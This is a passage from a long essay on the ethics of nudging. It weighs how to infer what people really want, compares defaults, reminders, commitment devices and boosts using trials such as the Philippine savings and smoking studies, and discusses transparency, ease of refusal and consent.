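Bill presumably did want to avoid a heart attack, though, and correcting his beliefs about fat would help him do that, much as the GPS in Sunstein's analogy helps a driver. But nobody can infer how much pleasure at meals he would give up for a lower risk. He can decide that himself if he is told about the risk, but not if a nudge changes his diet without changing his beliefs.

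### How many people admit to weakness of will

Sugden suspected that few people who ignore health advice see themselves as weak-willed. Sunstein replied that people who see themselves this way are common, such as Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started and finally quits because he can't bear the graphic images on the packets. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, "whether large or small". Seventy percent said they did, 22 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral.

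In his 2017 rejoinder, Sugden pointed out that one small issue in any part of life is enough for a yes to the survey question. The question also began with the words "Many people believe", which nudges respondents towards agreeing. A person can admit to overspending and still be content with how she eats, so the survey offers little support for any particular nudge.

Sunstein also cites large majorities in several countries who approve of nudges towards healthy living. This is weak evidence of what people want for themselves, because they may want the nudges only for others. To address this problem, Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 872 Americans and 843 Britons how acceptable they would find nudges aimed at their own exercise, diet, smoking, drinking and personal finances. On average, participants found all the nudges acceptable except a scheme that automatically enrolled people in investments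 and let the bank allocate the money. They were more favourable when they could easily see how a nudge worked. They also preferred nudges they expected to be effective, partly because they wanted to change.

This is better evidence than general approval, but two features of the study probably raised the ratings. Participants were told that all the methods were meant to help people make the best decisions for their own health and wellbeing. Only about one participant in seven smoked, so most of those who accepted a nudge against smoking had nothing to give up.

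### The hidden rational self

Infante and colleagues take the objection to latent preferences further. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, a method known as preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology is supposed to explain the shell's errors, but nobody explains how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

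"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" uses the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. It compares him with SuperReasoner, an imagined person who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If SuperReasoner could work out that fruit was better overall, he would take it wherever it was displayed. But he may know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake and still find that neither outweighs the other. He would then break no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is in front of him, as Joe does. So if a cafeteria director asks what Joe would choose without his errors, the answer may still depend on where she puts the cake.

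The critique still allows some claims that a person has made a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than it needs to for identical electricity has probably made one, because tariffs have an obvious ranking by price. There is no such ranking of apples and Mars bars. The critique also doesn't count against helping Edna, since nobody had to reconstruct her wish to join the pension plan.

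Defenders of purification have tried to explain it without the hidden agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that they can appeal to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. Purified preferences would then be the ones a person ought to have, given what she already cares about, rather than ones to be found inside her. This is more plausible, but it works only if what she already cares about determines a single set of preferences.

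### When both goals are her own

In *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism*, Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025) try to give helpers a firmer guide to what a person wants than her single choices. They distinguish terminal goals, which are a person's fundamental aims, from instrumental goals, which are the more manageable aims she adopts to reach them. For example, someone who wants a long life can't calculate how much one salad contributes to it, so she aims to eat more vegetables. Her preferences in a given situation come from whichever instrumental goals matter most to her at that moment.

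Krautwurm and Wichardt give the example of Alfons, whose terminal goals are social connection and a long and healthy life. Over the years he mostly eats well, exercises and sees people. One evening his friends want fast food, and he joins them so as not to stand out. Krautwurm and Wichardt don't consider this irrational, since it may be his best choice in the circumstances. But they think his long-run behaviour reveals what he ultimately wants, so an outsider could have grounds for helping him eat better without imposing foreign values on him.

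The model explains how a choice can be sensible at the time and still fit badly with someone's larger aims. It is less useful for resolving Alfons's conflict that evening, because health and friendship are both terminal goals. The hierarchy ranks living a long life above eating vegetables, but not above friendship. A nudge towards salad would need a further judgement that health should take priority that night, and one burger in years of healthy eating is weak support for that judgement.

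One of their suggestions avoids the problem, because if Alfons's friends became more accepting of people who eat healthily, he could have both the salad and the company. When a person endorses both goals, a helper should look for an arrangement like this first, because it doesn't require the helper to decide which goal matters more.

Inferring goals from long-run behaviour has a more serious weakness. Krautwurm and Wichardt recommend averaging a person's choices over many contexts, but by this method a man who has smoked every day for twenty years while wishing he could stop would look like someone whose goal is to smoke. Krautwurm and Wichardt acknowledge that such estimates can be wrong and that a helper who relies on a bad one may harm the person. What an addicted smoker says about his smoking is likely to be better evidence of his goals than how often he smokes.

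### When there is no settled preference

Two of Sunstein's examples involve people who had no preference before the nudge. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she is content with it. In a parallel world, she starts out in an expensive plan with broad coverage and prefers that one. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein concedes that people's own judgements can't determine which nudge to use in such cases, because Mary and Thomas will approve of either one. He thinks the choice architect must then consider directly which outcome is better for their welfare. People's own judgements can still rule out some nudges, such as one that leaves them with a lunch they dislike.

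Sugden doubts that even the approval is stable. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before the surgery, reads a medical website that stresses the risks. He may now wish he had refused. The doctor's framing produced a judgement that held only while Thomas saw the matter that way, rather than replacing one lasting preference with another.

Even a cleverer method might not discover what Thomas really wants. Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that sometimes there is nothing to discover. Her example is a choice between a small flat with a short commute and a large one close to nature. Someone might care about all these things without having a fixed rate at which she trades space against travel time. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires this person to settle on consistent preferences. But that doesn't mean her present attitudes determine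 which ones, since she could become consistent by favouring either flat. Until she does, her interests may be indeterminate.

Thoma warns that a helper may therefore correct choices that were never mistakes, such as going back and forth between the flats when doing so costs nothing. She also warns that people who fill the gap for someone else tend to use their own values. She suspects this has happened in the literature on nudging, where writers tend to presume that consumers really prefer the healthier option. Policymakers may have good reasons to favour health, but she thinks they should do so openly and under democratic control, without claiming that they are only following people's preferences.

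Sarah Raskoff argues on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that a nudge may not be harmless even when neither option goes against a person's interests. She distinguishes incomplete preferences from indifference, using a test from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in law and philosophy and prefers neither to the other. If she is indifferent, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should tip her towards law. If she still can't say which she prefers, her preferences are incomplete. Raskoff thinks incomplete preferences are common in serious medical decisions, such as whether to continue chemotherapy that is unlikely to work or enter a hospice.

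People can resolve such a choice by deciding how to weigh their values or what kind of person to be. Raskoff calls this formative autonomy, and a nudge can interfere with it. The person nudged into law may drift, becoming a lawyer because it was the easiest path and never settling whether she wanted to. Or she may adapt, and come to prefer law only because she is now a lawyer. Raskoff considers adapting arguably the greater loss, since the nudger has in effect given her a preference. This is a problem for any standard that relies on later approval, because the woman who adapts will report that she is happy with the result.

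The objection is strongest when the decision shapes a life and the person could realistically have made it herself. It matters little if someone drifts into eating oatmeal instead of pancakes. People also drift into decisions without being nudged, so a doctor doesn't protect Thomas's formative autonomy just by saying nothing. Raskoff accepts that not every violation is wrong overall, and leaves open how a person can make such a decision rationally. Still, a doctor who realises that Thomas has no settled view has a good reason to present both sets of risks and give him time, instead of choosing the frame that produces the answer she prefers.

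### Evidence about what someone wants

A helper can rarely observe which of the four explanations is true, so she has to work from indirect evidence. An earlier plan is useful evidence because the person made it away from the temptation. But people's circumstances also affect their plans, as they did for the workers who chose snacks while hungry. Krautwurm and Wichardt add that people asked to reflect calmly may give an answer that sounds respectable or flatters their self-image. A plan can also be out of date. It is stronger evidence if the person has repeated it recently and in different moods.

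Stability over time helps distinguish a lasting goal from a whim. But people's choices can also stay the same because of habit, inertia or a default. An employee who has saved 3 percent for ten years may never have thought about the rate. People can also keep a routine after their goals have changed, for instance after the birth of a child. Stability is therefore stronger evidence when a goal appears across different situations, including some where pursuing it took effort.

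Later regret can be misleading, even though it seems to be the most direct sign of a mistake. The woman in the cake example gets 12 units of pleasure from a slice and 10 units of harm. She judged it worth eating both a week ahead and at the table. By the next morning only the harm remains, so she may regret a choice that was good by her own standards. Bill's regret after his heart attack is similarly poor evidence of what he wanted before it. The absence of regret is also weak evidence, since Mary would be content with either health plan. Regret is most useful to a helper when the person expected it while choosing, as Thaler's guests seem to have done with the nuts.

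Explicit authorisation is the best evidence of the four, because the person herself says which goal she wants help with. Sugden suggests looking at how many people take up tools for restraining themselves, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock their own accounts for a fixed period. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one user in 900 each week, and less than 6 percent of users in a year even if nobody used it twice. So some gamblers want the restraint, but we can't conclude that the others don't, since some may not know about the button and others may be too caught up in gambling to press it.

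Authorisation can also be an unreliable guide to what a person wants. A gambler may lock his account in a passing mood after a heavy loss. Someone who asks a friend to help her eat better has not said whether that includes refusing cake at a birthday party. If she later asks for the cake, the friend again has to work out whether she is giving in or has changed her mind. This is easier if the friend asked her at the start how to treat such a request.

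## Choosing between defaults, reminders, commitments and training

A helper who knows what a person wants still has to decide how to help her get it. Take an employee who wants to save more for retirement but never gets round to it. Her employer could enrol her by default, remind her to join, or make her hand in a form saying yes or no. It could also give her a cooling-off period of a month to reverse whatever she signs. She could lock her money in an account until she is 60, which is a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises her own later choices. She could nudge herself by moving money on payday into a separate account labelled "retirement". Or she could take a course on pensions, which is a boost because it improves her skill at deciding.

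| Form | How it works | Who starts it | Does it engage reasoning? | What refusing costs | Conflict it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | One option takes effect if she does nothing | Usually someone else | Little, unless she takes it as advice | Noticing it and opting out | A settled goal blocked by inertia |
| Reminder | It brings a task to mind at a useful moment | Either | A little; she still has to act | Almost nothing | Forgetting |
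| Required choice | She has to pick an option by a deadline | Someone else | Yes, perhaps in a hurry | She can refuse any option, but not the choosing | Putting off a decision on which people differ |
| Cooling-off period | She has time to confirm or reverse a choice | Usually a law or company rule | It gives her time to think | Waiting | A passing mood or a pushy seller |
| Commitment device | It blocks or penalises giving in | The person | Yes when she signs, less afterwards | Nothing before she signs, the penalty afterwards | Strong temptation that she expects |
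| Self-nudge | She rearranges her own surroundings | The person | Yes when she sets it up | Undoing it, which is easy | Mild temptation that she expects |
| Boost | She learns a skill | Often a teacher, but she has to take part | Yes | Skipping the lesson | Missing knowledge, or goals she has to weigh herself |

### Making people choose

Present bias can explain why someone puts off a form for years. Suppose an employee counts the effort of filling in the form as a loss of 10 and each month outside the plan as a loss of 3, and gives future losses half weight. Waiting a month and then filling in the form seems to her a loss of only 6.5, half of 13, compared with 10 for doing it today. So she waits, and next month she faces the same comparison and waits again. Automatic enrolment removes the loss from waiting by putting her in the plan without the form, while required choice stops her from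 putting off the decision.

Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), studied a large American financial firm that had unintentionally required new employees to choose whether to join its 401(k) pension plan. Until November 1997, they had 30 days to return a form stating their choice. The form came in a packet with legally required paperwork, and only about 5 percent failed to return it. Then the firm moved to enrolment by telephone, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

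Three months after joining the firm, 69 percent of the employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41 percent of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after three and a half. The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and the firm changed other features of the plan at the same time, such as letting employees borrow from their accounts. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made the plan more attractive to the later group, which would mean the true effect was larger.

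The savings rates people chose matter more for autonomy than the number who joined. Employees who had to choose picked, on average, about the same rate that similar employees under the telephone system reached after 30 months. So required choice seems mostly to have brought forward decisions people would have made anyway. Under automatic enrolment, by contrast, about three-quarters of the people enrolled initially keep both the default contribution rate and the default investments, whether or not these suit them.

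Carroll and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model that requiring people to choose is best when they procrastinate badly and have very different needs, as in a firm that employs both young single parents who are short of cash and older people with little saved. A default is better when most people have the same needs, or when they know less than their employer about what suits them. Carroll and colleagues would therefore require employees to choose how much to save but set a default for how the money is invested. They judge what is good for people by the preferences those people would have without present bias, a standard that not everyone would accept.

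### Reminders and time to think

Reminders are the mildest of these forms, and they work when a person would act if she remembered, like the heart patient with his pills. They are less promising against temptation. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered about 600 smokers in the Philippines a pocket-sized card showing what smoking does, such as a blackened lung, to keep wherever they tended to smoke. More than 99 percent accepted one. A year later, 40 percent remembered the card and knew where it was, and 6 percent said they used it to avoid smoking. The study found little evidence that the cards helped anyone quit, probably because few smokers who want to quit have forgotten that smoking is bad for them.

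A cooling-off period suits choices that people make in a state they will soon leave, such as a purchase made after a long visit from a door-to-door salesman. Every cooling-off period contains a default. If the purchase stands unless the buyer cancels it, the seller benefits when buyers fail to act. Requiring buyers to confirm the purchase puts the seller at a disadvantage instead, and some buyers who wanted the goods will lose them because they don't confirm in time.

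The wait also has to come between the choice and the reward. Present bias has less influence on a shopper who has to order a cake a week ahead, but a week-long return period doesn't help one who can take the cake home today.

### Two trials of commitment devices

Commitment devices go further, because they penalize giving in to temptation or make it impossible. In theory, they should appeal mainly to people who expect to give in, since for anyone else they only remove options. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank offered 710 clients an account that paid the ordinary interest rate but locked their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. They could withdraw early only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area. Of these clients, 202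 (28 percent) opened an account.

The researchers had earlier asked everyone to choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. Some women were impatient about the present but patient about the future, the pattern that present bias produces. They were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. Among men, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

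After a year, clients assigned to the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. That was 82 percent of what they had in the bank at the start, but the estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only by a lenient standard. A third group had received a visit encouraging them to save but no new account, and the average difference between this group and the one assigned to the offer could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for the share of clients who increased their savings by more than a fifth, a measure that a few large savers can't distort. The offer raised that share by 6 percentage points compared with encouragement alone.

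Half of the accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos after a year. The account stopped people from withdrawing money but didn't make them deposit any, so it could do little for someone who struggled to make deposits. The bank offered automatic transfers, which would have helped, but only 2 of the 202 clients wanted them. However, when 110 accounts reached their chosen date, clients renewed 109 of them instead of withdrawing the money. That suggests they approved of the arrangement, though small balances and inertia may explain some of the renewals. Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous, since clients might have needed the money they had locked away.

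Giné and colleagues tested a harsher contract with the same bank. Its staff approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account. A smoker paid in at least 50 pesos ($1) at the start and whatever he liked over the next six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all the money if he passed and gave it to charity if he failed. Only 83 (11 percent) signed. On average they put in about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

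Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave smokers in every group a surprise test. The offer had raised the share who passed by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, compared with a rate of about 9 to 15 percent in the control group. The range depends on what one assumes about people who refused the test or whom the bank couldn't find. This is a large effect for a treatment against smoking. (Karlan was president of a company that offers such contracts online, and Zinman advised it, as they disclose.)

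However, 66 percent of the smokers who signed failed the six-month test and lost their money. Most had paid in little after the start, which limited their losses. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the contract itself. In the largest round of the trial, 24 percent of the signers who took the surprise test passed it, compared with 18 percent of those who had declined the contract and 14 percent of the control group. The signers were too few to account for the whole difference between the smokers offered the contract and the control group. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have prompted some people to try quitting without it. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

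### What low take-up shows

Although only 11 percent accepted the contract, most of the smokers who declined it also wanted to quit eventually. Of those who declined, 72 percent had told the bank's staff that they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, but only 16 percent wanted to stop right away. For many of them, the contract started too soon. They may have been procrastinating, or they may have had a reasonable view about when to attempt something difficult. Nearly half of those who declined also predicted that they would quit within six months, and people who expect to quit on their own have no reason to risk their money, even if they are too optimistic.

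Take-up also depends on convenience. In the first two rounds, the bank chose at random whether to collect smokers' deposits every week or have them visit a branch. Giné and colleagues' counts imply that about 22 percent signed with collection and only 4 percent without it. A difference in how much the two groups wanted to quit probably doesn't explain that gap. Some smokers may have liked the convenience, and others the pressure of knowing that somebody would come.

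Other commitments are much more popular. In a study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, cited by Giné and colleagues, 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their own coursework. The students did better with deadlines, though they didn't always set the best ones. J-PAL (2021), a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reviewed 12 randomised evaluations of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

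Low take-up shows that few people want a particular contract on particular terms, so a helper can't justify imposing it on the rest by claiming that they really want it. But they may still have the goal, and they might accept a milder form of help. High take-up wouldn't show that the contract is good for the people who sign it either, since most of the smokers who signed failed to quit and had to pay.

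### The case for boosts and self-nudges

In *Nudging and Boosting*, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) question an assumption behind much nudging, that people's weaknesses as decision-makers are widespread and hard to correct. People can often learn to decide better. A patient who learns to ask "out of how many?" when told that a drug doubles some risk can ask it of every doctor she sees. In *Boosting good decisions*, Hertwig argues that such skills needn't cost much to teach and that they protect people against companies' nudges. A cafeteria owner may agree to move the chocolate away from the till while the shop next door refuses, but a customer can use her skills in both places.

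Boosts have a further advantage when a person's goals conflict, because the helper doesn't have to know which goal should take priority. For example, an employer who sets a default savings rate has to choose the rate, but one who teaches employees to work out how much retirement income a given rate will give them at 65 can let each of them decide whether it is worth less take-home pay now.

People can also learn to arrange their own surroundings. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) argue in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* that people can often turn a policymaker's nudge into one they use on themselves, which avoids most worries about paternalism and manipulation. In The Decision Lab's *Giving People The Tools To Nudge Themselves*, Samuli Reijula explains that this starts with telling people about problems of self-control and how nudges can help. A person who knows she eats whatever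 is in view can put the biscuits in a high cupboard. Enoch would say she still loses a little autonomy, but she can take the biscuits down whenever she likes.

The savings trial in the Philippines suggests that people want this kind of help. For a small fee, the bank sold clients a locked money box that only the bank had a key to, and 167 of the 202 clients with locked accounts bought one. The box was easy to break, so it worked more like a self-nudge than a real restriction.

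The main objection is that boosts and self-nudges take effort. Behavioral Scientist's *Building the Behavior Change Toolkit* concedes that boosts require some motivation and ability to learn, so nudges may work better for people who lack them. This could leave the worst-off behind. A single parent with two jobs may benefit most from a household finance course but have the least time to take it. Voluntary help tends to attract people who already have some advantages. In the savings trial, clients with some college education were 8 percentage points more likely to open the locked account. By contrast, required choice at the American firm increased pension savings mainly among the half of employees who had saved least, by getting them to join the plan sooner.

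Knowing what to do may also not be enough. All the smokers in the Philippines, including the control group, received a leaflet with tips on how to quit, and most kept smoking. A boost against temptation has to teach people how to handle it, not just why they should resist it.

Researchers have only recently begun to compare boosts and nudges directly in everyday settings. In *A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation*, Paunov, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned residents of student housing in Stockholm to three groups and analysed data from 140 of them over a 24-week trial. People in the nudge group saw their weekly electricity use compared with the average and with that of the thriftiest 15 percent, along with a smiling or frowning face. People in the boost group put stickers near the stove, sink, fridge and shower,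 and could scan them each week for a new tip, such as how to defrost a freezer. They also saw their own electricity use, but not anyone else's. The control group got neither the nudge nor the boost. The analysis counts everyone in the boost group, including those who ignored the stickers. This is the right comparison for anyone choosing between the two, because a boost doesn't help people who ignore it.

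An earlier 29-week trial in student housing used similar stickers. The boosted residents used 6 percent less electricity than a group that received only basic information, while the nudged residents used 20 percent more. Only the difference between the boosted and nudged groups was statistically reliable, and the analysis covered just 65 people. The boosted residents didn't do reliably better on a quiz about saving energy, so it is uncertain whether new skills explain the difference. Unlike the Stockholm trial, this one had no untreated group and no readings from before it began.

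### Adding a prompt to reflect

A helper may be able to both nudge people and get them to think. Banerjee and John (2021), in *Nudge plus*, propose combining a nudge with something that makes people reflect, either as part of the nudge or close to it. They hope this will help preserve people's autonomy. In slides for the London School of Economics, Peter John discusses a message telling patients that missed appointments cost money. A patient has to follow a short argument to respond to it, so even this simple nudge involves some thought. John describes the reflection in most nudges as passive, and a nudge plus is supposed to make it active.

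An employer could apply the idea to the pension default by enrolling new staff at 3 percent and asking them, on the same day, to write down what income they want at 65 and whether 3 percent will provide it. An employee who does this and stays at 3 percent has made more of a decision than one who never opened the letter, and on Enoch's account too, she has lost less autonomy.

But people can answer a prompt without thinking, just as they tick a box to say they have read the terms and conditions. Reflection also does little against temptation if it comes at the wrong time. The woman who can't resist cake may have thought carefully about it in January and still eat it when it is in front of her. The writer of a prompt can also slant it. Asking an employee what income she wants at 65 directs her attention to retirement and away from her overdue rent, so a fair prompt would ask about both.

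### A rule for choosing

The obvious rule is to find out what stops the person from doing what she wants, then choose the help that addresses that obstacle and leaves as much as possible to her. If she doesn't know enough, she needs training. If she forgets, she needs a reminder. If she keeps putting off a decision, she should be required to choose. A default is appropriate only where most people in her position want much the same thing or where the question is too technical for them to judge. If she expects to be tempted, she could try a self-nudge first and a commitment device if that fails. If a mood or a salesman is rushing her, she needs time. If she hasn't settled what she wants, she needs time and information, and the help should avoid anything that would settle it for her.

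The rule fails when nobody can tell what the obstacle is. A man who keeps smoking may be addicted and need a contract, may be too optimistic about quitting next month and need a more realistic forecast, or may be content to smoke and need no help. Offering him a choice of several forms of help is safer than guessing, but an organisation that deals with thousands of people often has to pick one for all of them.

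Sometimes a default is unavoidable, even where the rule advises against one. The firm that required its employees to choose still had to decide what would happen to the few who never returned the form, and it left them out of the plan. Choosing the approach that leaves the most to the person can also fail. People who don't realise that they will give in may need the most help, but they are the least likely to ask for it because they see no reason to restrain themselves beforehand.

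Commitment devices are the riskiest choice when a person cares about both of her conflicting goals. A contract that fines a woman for every slice of cake she eats at work would help her on most days, but it would also fine her for sharing a colleague's birthday cake. She could include an exception for birthdays, but only if she thought of it before signing.

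## Disclosure, ease of refusal and consent

A woman who signs a contract not to eat cake at work knows what she has signed. An employee whose employer enrols her in a pension plan may not realise that anyone has nudged her or that she can leave, and nobody asked for her agreement. Philosophers who think nudging can be compatible with autonomy usually address this by requiring the nudger to disclose the nudge, make it easy to refuse, and have some form of consent. Each requirement has a demanding version and a version that requires almost nothing.

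### Announcing nudges and making them noticeable

Most later writers use Bovens's distinction between two kinds of transparency. Type transparency means telling people that a kind of nudge is in use, for example by announcing that a city's cafeterias arrange food to encourage healthy eating. Token transparency means making each instance noticeable, perhaps with a sign next to the salads. Bovens thinks type transparency is too weak, because a government could announce that it uses subliminal messages and people would be no better at spotting them. But a sign beside every shelf would be absurd, and he expected some nudges to stop working once people noticed them. So he settled on a standard in between, which requires that a watchful person be able to identify each nudge and the intention behind it.

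In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) adds that this shouldn't take unreasonable effort. He thinks most nudges would meet this standard and compare well with other policies, because it is easier to see why a cafeteria moved its salads than to work out how European farm subsidies affect the choice of vegetables in a shop. That is a fair point about understanding policies, but a shopper can respond sensibly to a price without knowing about the subsidy behind it, whereas a diner who doesn't know why the salads moved may not realise there is anything to respond to.

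It also matters when people notice a nudge. Ivanković (2019), in *The Liberal Politics of Behavioral Enhancement*, gives the example of fake potholes painted on a road to slow traffic. A driver realises what they are only after braking, whereas a shopper can see a red, yellow or green health label before choosing. Most patients never notice that a doctor has described an operation by its survival rate instead of its death rate. Noticing afterwards can be enough for the driver, who will recognise the fake potholes next time, but it is much less use to someone who may buy a house only once.

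### Watchfulness

Ivanković, who developed this part of his account with Bart Engelen, tries to specify how watchful people must be for nudges. Accepting only nudges that an untrained person would spot would rule out many useful ones. Training everyone to spot every nudge would be exhausting and would defeat one purpose of nudging, which is to save people's attention for decisions they care about more. Experts could watch for nudges and warn everyone else, who would then depend on them.

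He therefore treats watchfulness as an opportunity that people can take up. They can go along with nudges towards goals they share without thinking, and look more closely when a nudge might lead them towards something they don't want. For this to work, people need a basic education in how defaults and framing affect choices. Governments have to publish a register of their nudges and the purpose of each, and the public has to debate those purposes. There must also be enough experts in fields such as medicine to warn others about nudges that are hard to spot.

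This account relies on people noticing when a nudge goes against something they care about. A man who orders a burger and finds a salad next to it would probably notice. An employee who meant to save 10 percent of her pay but stayed at the default 3 percent for years seems less likely to, since nothing about her monthly payslip would strike her as odd. A register wouldn't help her much either, unless something first gave her a reason to look at it.

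Some people also remain susceptible to a nudge after they know about it. The main example is framing, because there is evidence that framing affects even careful thinkers. Ivanković accepts this and concludes that governments have strong reasons not to use nudges that people can't resist even after disclosure.

### The cost of leaving and the ability to leave

Opting out can require time, money or effort, such as a phone call, a fee or a signature. Whether someone is psychologically able to opt out is a separate question. The philosopher Yashar Saghai calls a nudge easily resistible only if the person can become aware of the influence and hold back from what it prompts her to do. A one-click opt-out takes almost no effort, but it is useless to an employee who doesn't know she is enrolled, or who intends to opt out but keeps putting it off.

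De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent, contrary to what many writers assume. For instance, a diner who dislikes salad can walk past it without knowing why it is at eye level. If De Marco and Douglas are right, a designer has to check disclosure and ease of refusal separately, because neither guarantees the other.

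Riccardo Rebonato, a critic of nudging, doubts that a nudge can be both effective and easy to refuse. He argues that if a default works because people are too inert to change it, their right to opt out makes little difference in practice, and that it matters less the more effective the default is.

### Mills's four conditions

Mills (2015), in *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture*, answers Rebonato while defending a set of conditions for nudging. Heteronomy is the opposite of autonomy, and in Mills's sense a person acts heteronomously when something moves her to act by overriding or subverting her own will. He argues that a nudge doesn't threaten autonomy if it meets four conditions:

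1. It is in line with ends that a competent person authentically prefers.
2. She can easily avoid it.
3. It is public. In the stronger version, the nudger has reasons that the people affected could be expected to share. In the weaker version, they understand the policy as well as if they had agreed to it.
4. It is transparent, both about the kinds of nudge in use and about the situations in which people will meet them.

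Mills takes the second condition to mean that people must be able to avoid a nudge, not just reverse it later. Refusing must take almost no effort or money at the time. If a company charges people by default and refunds those who complain, the charge is reversible, but people still have to notice it, complain and wait for their money.

Mills replies to Rebonato that effectiveness and easy refusal conflict only when a nudge pushes someone against her will. This answer works for Edna, who had always meant to join her pension plan and has no wish to leave, so her inertia isn't trapping her. But her university enrols everyone, including people who badly need the cash now, and they may be just as inert as she is. The same default can therefore meet Mills's conditions for one employee but not for another. Mills recommends defaults that each person can adjust, which would reduce the problem but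 wouldn't help employees who never look at the settings.

Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, also offers limited protection. It requires that a nudge be defensible in public, but Hansen and Jespersen argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013) that a nudge may be unacceptable even if it satisfies the principle. One reason to agree is that a nudge can be publicly defensible even if nobody has been told about it.

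### Consent before, during and after a nudge

People who agree to a nudge seem to have little reason to complain about it, but they can agree in several senses. The clearest is prior consent, given before the nudge takes effect. Employees who sign up for Save More Tomorrow, for example, agree in advance to save part of their next pay rise. But prior consent can still bind people who no longer want what they agreed to. The smokers in the Philippines who deposited money and promised to quit had also consented beforehand, but they couldn't get the money back if they changed their minds.

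Standing consent lasts only until the person withdraws it. Schmidt borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit: someone who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his candy cabinet. The partner can refuse him candy tonight but must return the key on 24 hours' notice. Schmidt stresses that this differs from consenting once and then losing control, because he can always change the terms on which his partner acts.

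The 24 hours' notice would also help the friend who can't tell whether a woman asking for cake is giving in to temptation or has changed her mind. A craving will usually pass within a day, but a change of mind probably won't, so the delay can show which it is without giving the friend the final say.

Hypothetical consent means that a person would agree if asked. The weaker version of Mills's publicity condition is close to this, since it requires that people understand a policy as if they had agreed to it. Hypothetical consent is useful when asking is impossible, but the nudger has to guess the person's answer, which raises the same difficulties as guessing what she would choose if she made no mistakes. Nudgers who can easily ask, as employers usually can, have little excuse for guessing.

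People can also approve of a nudge afterwards, as Thaler's dinner guests did when they thanked him for removing the cashew nuts. Their thanks gave him a good reason to do it again at the next party. But later approval can't authorise what has already happened, and sometimes the nudge produces that approval, as with Mary's health plan.

Not opting out is evidence of consent only if the person knew she could refuse, understood roughly what would happen if she didn't, and could have refused with little trouble.

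### Consent to an operation

A doctor who operates without valid consent seriously wrongs the patient, even if the operation goes well, so it matters whether a nudge can invalidate the patient's consent. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, tests an answer that combines three conditions from the wider debate. The patient must be able to become aware of the nudge (transparency). Her way of deciding must be somewhat reliable, so that she doesn't get it right only by accident (rationality). And she must be able to resist the nudge without much effort or special psychological skill (easy resistibility).

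Kiener's first example is Betty, who has early cervical cancer but refuses surgery because she feels well and distrusts her doctor. She is racist, and the doctor is black. She also believes that white men from her religious community are almost infallible. The doctor arranges for a nurse who fits that description to tell her to take the medical evidence seriously and then make up her own mind. Betty doesn't know about the arrangement, couldn't resist the nurse's influence if she tried, and trusts him for bad reasons, so none of the three conditions is met. But she then looks at the evidence, sees how stubborn she has been, and agrees to the surgery because it will cure her. Kiener concludes that her consent is valid.

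In the second example, Alan often says in public that people have a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never volunteered because he hates medical procedures. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, surprises him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan recognises every trick Carl is using, thinks about whether to go along with it, and has enough interview experience to dodge the question. But it has been a long day, and he says yes. All three conditions hold, yet Kiener thinks Alan's consent isn't valid.

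Betty's case is convincing because the nurse nudged her to consider the evidence, and the evidence then persuaded her to have the surgery. A nudge of this kind can still spoil consent, for example if a doctor makes some of the evidence prominent and plays down the rest. Alan's case is less convincing. If he could easily have refused, it is natural to say that Carl treated him badly but that Alan's agreement counts. If the pressure of the audience was strong enough to invalidate his agreement, perhaps refusing wasn't easy.

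Kiener suggests replacing the three conditions with a single test, under which a nudge undermines voluntary consent if and only if the nudger can't justify it to the patient. A doctor could apply this test by imagining that she has to explain the nudge to her patient. Thomas's answer, for example, depends on whether his doctor stresses the danger of having an operation or of refusing it. She could easily explain why she described both dangers, but it would be much harder to tell him that she mentioned only one because she wanted him to say yes. The test is less useful for a doctor who is convinced that she knows best, since she may find her own explanation good enough.

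### Who controls the nudger

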